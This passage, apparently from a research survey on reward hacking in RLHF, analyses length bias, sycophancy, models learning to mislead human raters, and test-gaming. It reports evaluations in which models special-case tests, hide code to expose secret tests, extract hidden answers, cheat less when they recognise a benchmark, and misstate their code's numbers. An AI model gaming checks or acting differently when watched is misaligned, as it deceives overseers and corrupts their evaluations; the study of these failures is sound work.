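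Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt, and one of them is gibberish that the reward model badly overrates. The table shows how strongly an average policy-gradient update pushes each response up or down, which is the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. It also shows how often the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight 1 would give each response.

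| Response | Starting probability | Score | Push from the first update | Ideal policy under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 90% | 1 | −0.09 | About 0% |
| Padded answer | 10% | 2 | +0.09 | About 0% |
| Gibberish | One in a trillion | 40 | +0.00000000004 | Over 99.99% |

The objective overwhelmingly favours gibberish, but training pushes the padded answer up about two billion times harder. In practice no run would sample the gibberish, and the policy would settle on padding. Best-of-1,000 would also choose padding almost every time. An analysis that assumes the policy reaches the optimum of its objective can therefore predict a much worse failure than training produces. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about KL penalties is open to this objection.

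Turner's argument is less reassuring about errors that the model does sample. If a flaw appears once in a million responses and a training run samples a hundred million, the flaw turns up about 100 times. GRPO then reinforces it strongly. When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its weight in the update is 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. This weighting helps a model learn from a rare correct solution, but it would reinforce a rare exploit that passes the check just as much.

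Each update also changes what the model writes next, so many small steps can take it far from where it started. Partial credit led Sun and colleagues' model to programs it had essentially never written. If a reward model gives each longer answer a higher score, the policy can gradually reach answers far longer than it would have written at first. Zhang and colleagues also trained their attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its search started among gibberish, where the reward models' extreme errors were.

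A capable model may also search for high-scoring answers itself. If it can consider several answers, predict which one the reward model would score highest, and write that one, then each high score reinforces the habit of predicting the reward model. Turner's argument about what policy-gradient training tends to produce does not rule this out. The model could then find answers that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, which would make a policy-gradient method more like an explicit maximizer.

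## Reward hacking where the proxy is wrong on familiar outputs

Keeping a language model near answers it could already write does not help when the reward model overrates those answers. Human labelers have biases, such as preferring long or confident answers, and the reward model learns these biases from their choices.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from PPO comes from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes for technical answers on Stack Exchange (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

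| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

In the labels, the longer answer won only somewhat more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, so the models exaggerated a weak tendency. To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better after training, and almost all of the gain in score came from longer answers.

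The reward models made these mistakes on their own training data. They scored the two answers in most labelled pairs almost equally. Their confident predictions closely followed the rule that longer is better, and nearly all their confident mistakes on training pairs favoured the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and did little or no better than the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that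 the KL penalty pushed the length-only policies towards more descriptive answers, since padding and repetition would have moved them further from the starting model.

A stronger KL penalty did not remove the bias toward longer answers. With three times the usual weight, the WebGPT policy's answers averaged 120 tokens, compared with 169 for the labelled answers, so their average length was well within the range the labels covered. Longer answers still accounted for about 85% of the remaining reward gain, and the judges preferred the ordinary PPO policy to this one 55% of the time.

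### Agreeable answers and persuaded raters

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how a reward model learns this preference and a policy then learns *sycophancy*, the habit of endorsing a user's opinions, right or wrong. It cites a test of twelve models in which larger models were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at working out what the user believed.

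*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns cover only questions and programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

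| Task and reward used in training | Rise in raters' approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

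Raters' approval rose while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless.

Two faults contribute to these figures. Before training, raters already accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers to questions, so their judgement was poor even on ordinary answers. Training then shifted the style of the wrong answers away from familiar text. Wolf and colleagues corrected their reward model by retraining it on fresh labels for each new policy's answers, but that would not work here, because the same raters would approve even more of the new errors.

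More careful judgement helps. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and each comparison used 250 questions, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

### Plenty of data and a confident mistake

Suppose labellers compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one 10,000 times, and choose the wrong one 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the wrong answer a lead of

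$$\log\frac{0.62}{0.38}\approx 0.49$$

with a standard error of about 0.02. An uncertainty penalty of three standard errors would subtract about 0.06, which is too little to change the ranking. Five reward models trained on these labels would agree, as Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did when every member overrated lists. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error and leave the lead at 0.49.

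A support constraint would not exclude the wrong answer either, because that answer appears in the data 10,000 times. The density-ratio bound does not help, because staying near the data does not reduce the reward model's error on that data.

The pessimism theorem gives no guarantee here either. Standard errors and disagreement between models measure the gap between the learned score and what these labellers would choose. If the labellers choose badly, the learned score can match their choices closely and still be far from the true reward.

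### Removing spurious features from the reward model

If a reward model scores the wrong features, a developer can try to remove them. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length by discarding labelled pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation hardly changed. The method works only for features that the developer already suspects.

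Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to remove spurious features without naming them in advance. Their reward model, CausalRM, handles the list of features that its pretrained network computes for an answer as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the list into two shorter ones, a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part.
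2. The score depends only on the causal part, which learns to predict people's choices while keeping as little other information as possible.
3. A second scorer tries to predict the same choices from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
4. A decoder rebuilds the original list from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.

They trained policies on mathematics with PPO and checked the final answers, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

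| Reward model | GSM8K and MATH | Five other sets of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM clearly beat the ordinary reward model but was only slightly ahead of GoalRM, an earlier method that learns features by contrasting preferred and rejected answers. Training against InfoRM, Miao and colleagues' compressed reward model, left the policy much worse than it started. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because InfoRM's scores kept rising while accuracy fell.

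They also planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. They call this a test of sycophancy, though the phrase is a stock opening and doesn't express agreement with the user. On familiar kinds of conversation, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

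If Yang and colleagues added the phrase to each answer independently, a rule that picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right on 80% of the training pairs. The ordinary reward model achieved only 70.6% without the phrase, so the model's reliance on the phrase is unsurprising.

CausalRM's robustness is harder to explain. Its causal part learns whatever predicts people's choices, and the planted phrase predicted them very well, so the second scorer should push the phrase out of the non-causal part and into the score. The method has no other information about which features are spurious, so the same objective should also keep length, agreement or confidence whenever labellers reward them. The experiment is good evidence that CausalRM ignored this one phrase, but the training objective gives little reason to expect it to ignore biases that real labellers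 share.

In the mathematics data, CausalRM's scores barely changed with length, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of what Singhal and colleagues found. A developer therefore cannot assume which way a bias will run. People's choices alone also cannot show whether they liked an answer for its length or for the extra information in it. Separating the two requires comparing answers that differ in only one of them, or checking the answers against the facts.

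### Programmed checks

Wen and colleagues computed the reward in their programming task from tests rather than a learned model. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Raters in their pilot study had judged programs in much the same way, writing about 2.4 simple tests for each.

Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, although training had never used those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests.

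A check like this makes no estimates, so it has no extrapolation error. Its result is exact for every possible program, much as the cleaning robot's proxy was exact for every action. The error is in what the check rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker looking only at the final answer may give the same reward to a valid proof and a fabricated one.

Suppose a model writes programs for two tasks. On the easier task, 20% of its attempts are correct and 1% are special-cased, meaning that they recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs, so 95% of the passing attempts are correct. On the harder task, 0.1% of attempts are correct and 1% are again special-cased, so only 9% of the passing attempts are correct.

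A KL penalty does not change these shares. The optimal policy under the penalty raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor, because they all earn the same reward. The same holds for a chi-squared penalty, or any other that depends only on the density ratio. A policy that learns to pass the harder task nearly every time would then special-case it in about 91% of its attempts. Special-cased programs are not unusual for the starting model, which writes one in every 100 attempts.

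In a 2025 Anthropic study, a model learned to cheat the checks in coding environments that the company used for real training, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding. Wang and colleagues likewise cite evidence that cheating on one kind of task can carry over to others. A mistake in one check can therefore affect much more than the tasks it scores. Here the error spreads through the model's generalization rather than through bootstrapping.

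### GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks

Frontier developers rarely publish their training rewards, so most outside evidence comes from evaluations of finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests frontier AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

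GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
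|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

These choices resemble the ways an offline learner can treat uncertain data. Counting a cheating attempt as a success means trusting the score everywhere. Counting it as a failure is a form of pessimism and may put the estimate too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving it out keeps only the attempts where the score measures what METR intended, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

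The resemblance is limited because an offline algorithm can estimate from its log which actions are rare, while METR had to identify cheating by examining what the model did. The accuracy of METR's two lower estimates therefore depends on how well it detected cheating.

### What cheating rates can settle

Later tests give very different rates for the same model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, appears in three of them.

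| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety | 11% | Muse Spark 1.3 39%, Gemini 75%, Grok 78% |
| An unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, November 2026 | About 30% | Claude Fable 5.2 about 10% |

The Gray Swan figures come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the CheatBench figures from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, and the third benchmark's figures from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In both the Gray Swan and CheatBench results, Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Gemini and Grok models, but the rates depend heavily on the tasks and on the definition of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less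 Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but many researchers would call it careless and harmful rather than gaming a score.

Impossible tasks avoid part of this problem, because any attempt that passes must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Discouraging cheating lowered the rate for both models, but these figures don't measure how often either model cheats on problems it could solve.

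A low cheating rate can also mean that the model recognises the test. In one environment, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to miss, because the model described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code.

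METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far less misconduct, METR would become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection. METR was not fully independent, because OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

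None of these tests can show why a model cheats. Its training may have rewarded the same trick on familiar tasks, which would mean the training check was wrong on ordinary outputs. The training checks may instead have been sound, with the model generalizing badly to an unfamiliar test. The model may also have inferred from the prompt that only the score mattered. Telling these explanations apart would require the training tasks, the rewards and a sample of the programs that earned them. Developers can look for the trick in their own training logs, but outsiders generally cannot. Most benchmarks also rely on a guess at the true objective, based on the wording of the task, and developers and testers may disagree about which shortcuts the task allows.

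### The designer's assumptions

A defender of the offline comparison can reply that a programmed check also contains an estimate. Whoever wrote the tests assumed that a program that passes them has almost certainly solved the task. That assumption came from experience with programs written by people, or by earlier models, that were honestly trying to solve such tasks. A policy that special-cases the tests writes programs outside that experience, so the assumption fails in the same way as a critic's estimate of an unlogged action.

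The two-task example supports this reply. The tasks used the same tests and differed only in difficulty, yet 95% of passing programs were correct on the easier task and 9% on the harder one. Wen and colleagues' raters give real evidence for the reply, since their simple tests caught the starting model's typical mistakes but missed the trained model's. METR's definition of cheating also refers to the designer's assumptions, contrasting cheating with "solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints".

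The reply also suggests a remedy in which, before training on a new kind of task, a developer has people read a sample of the programs that pass the tests and trusts the tests only if most of the sample is correct. This applies a support constraint to tasks instead of answers. It would accept the easier task in the example and reject the harder one until its tests improve.

But the reply can be stretched to cover every failure, because any bad reward reflects some assumption that once seemed reasonable. It is useful only where the assumption held on familiar cases. The assumption did not hold for the raters who accepted nearly half of the wrong answers before any training, or for the reward models that were confidently wrong about their own training pairs. Even where the reply applies, the check does not provide the information needed for the remedy. The policy's probabilities can show how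 far it has moved from the starting model, but special-cased and correct programs earn the same reward. To tell them apart, a developer has to read the programs or run tests that the model has not seen.
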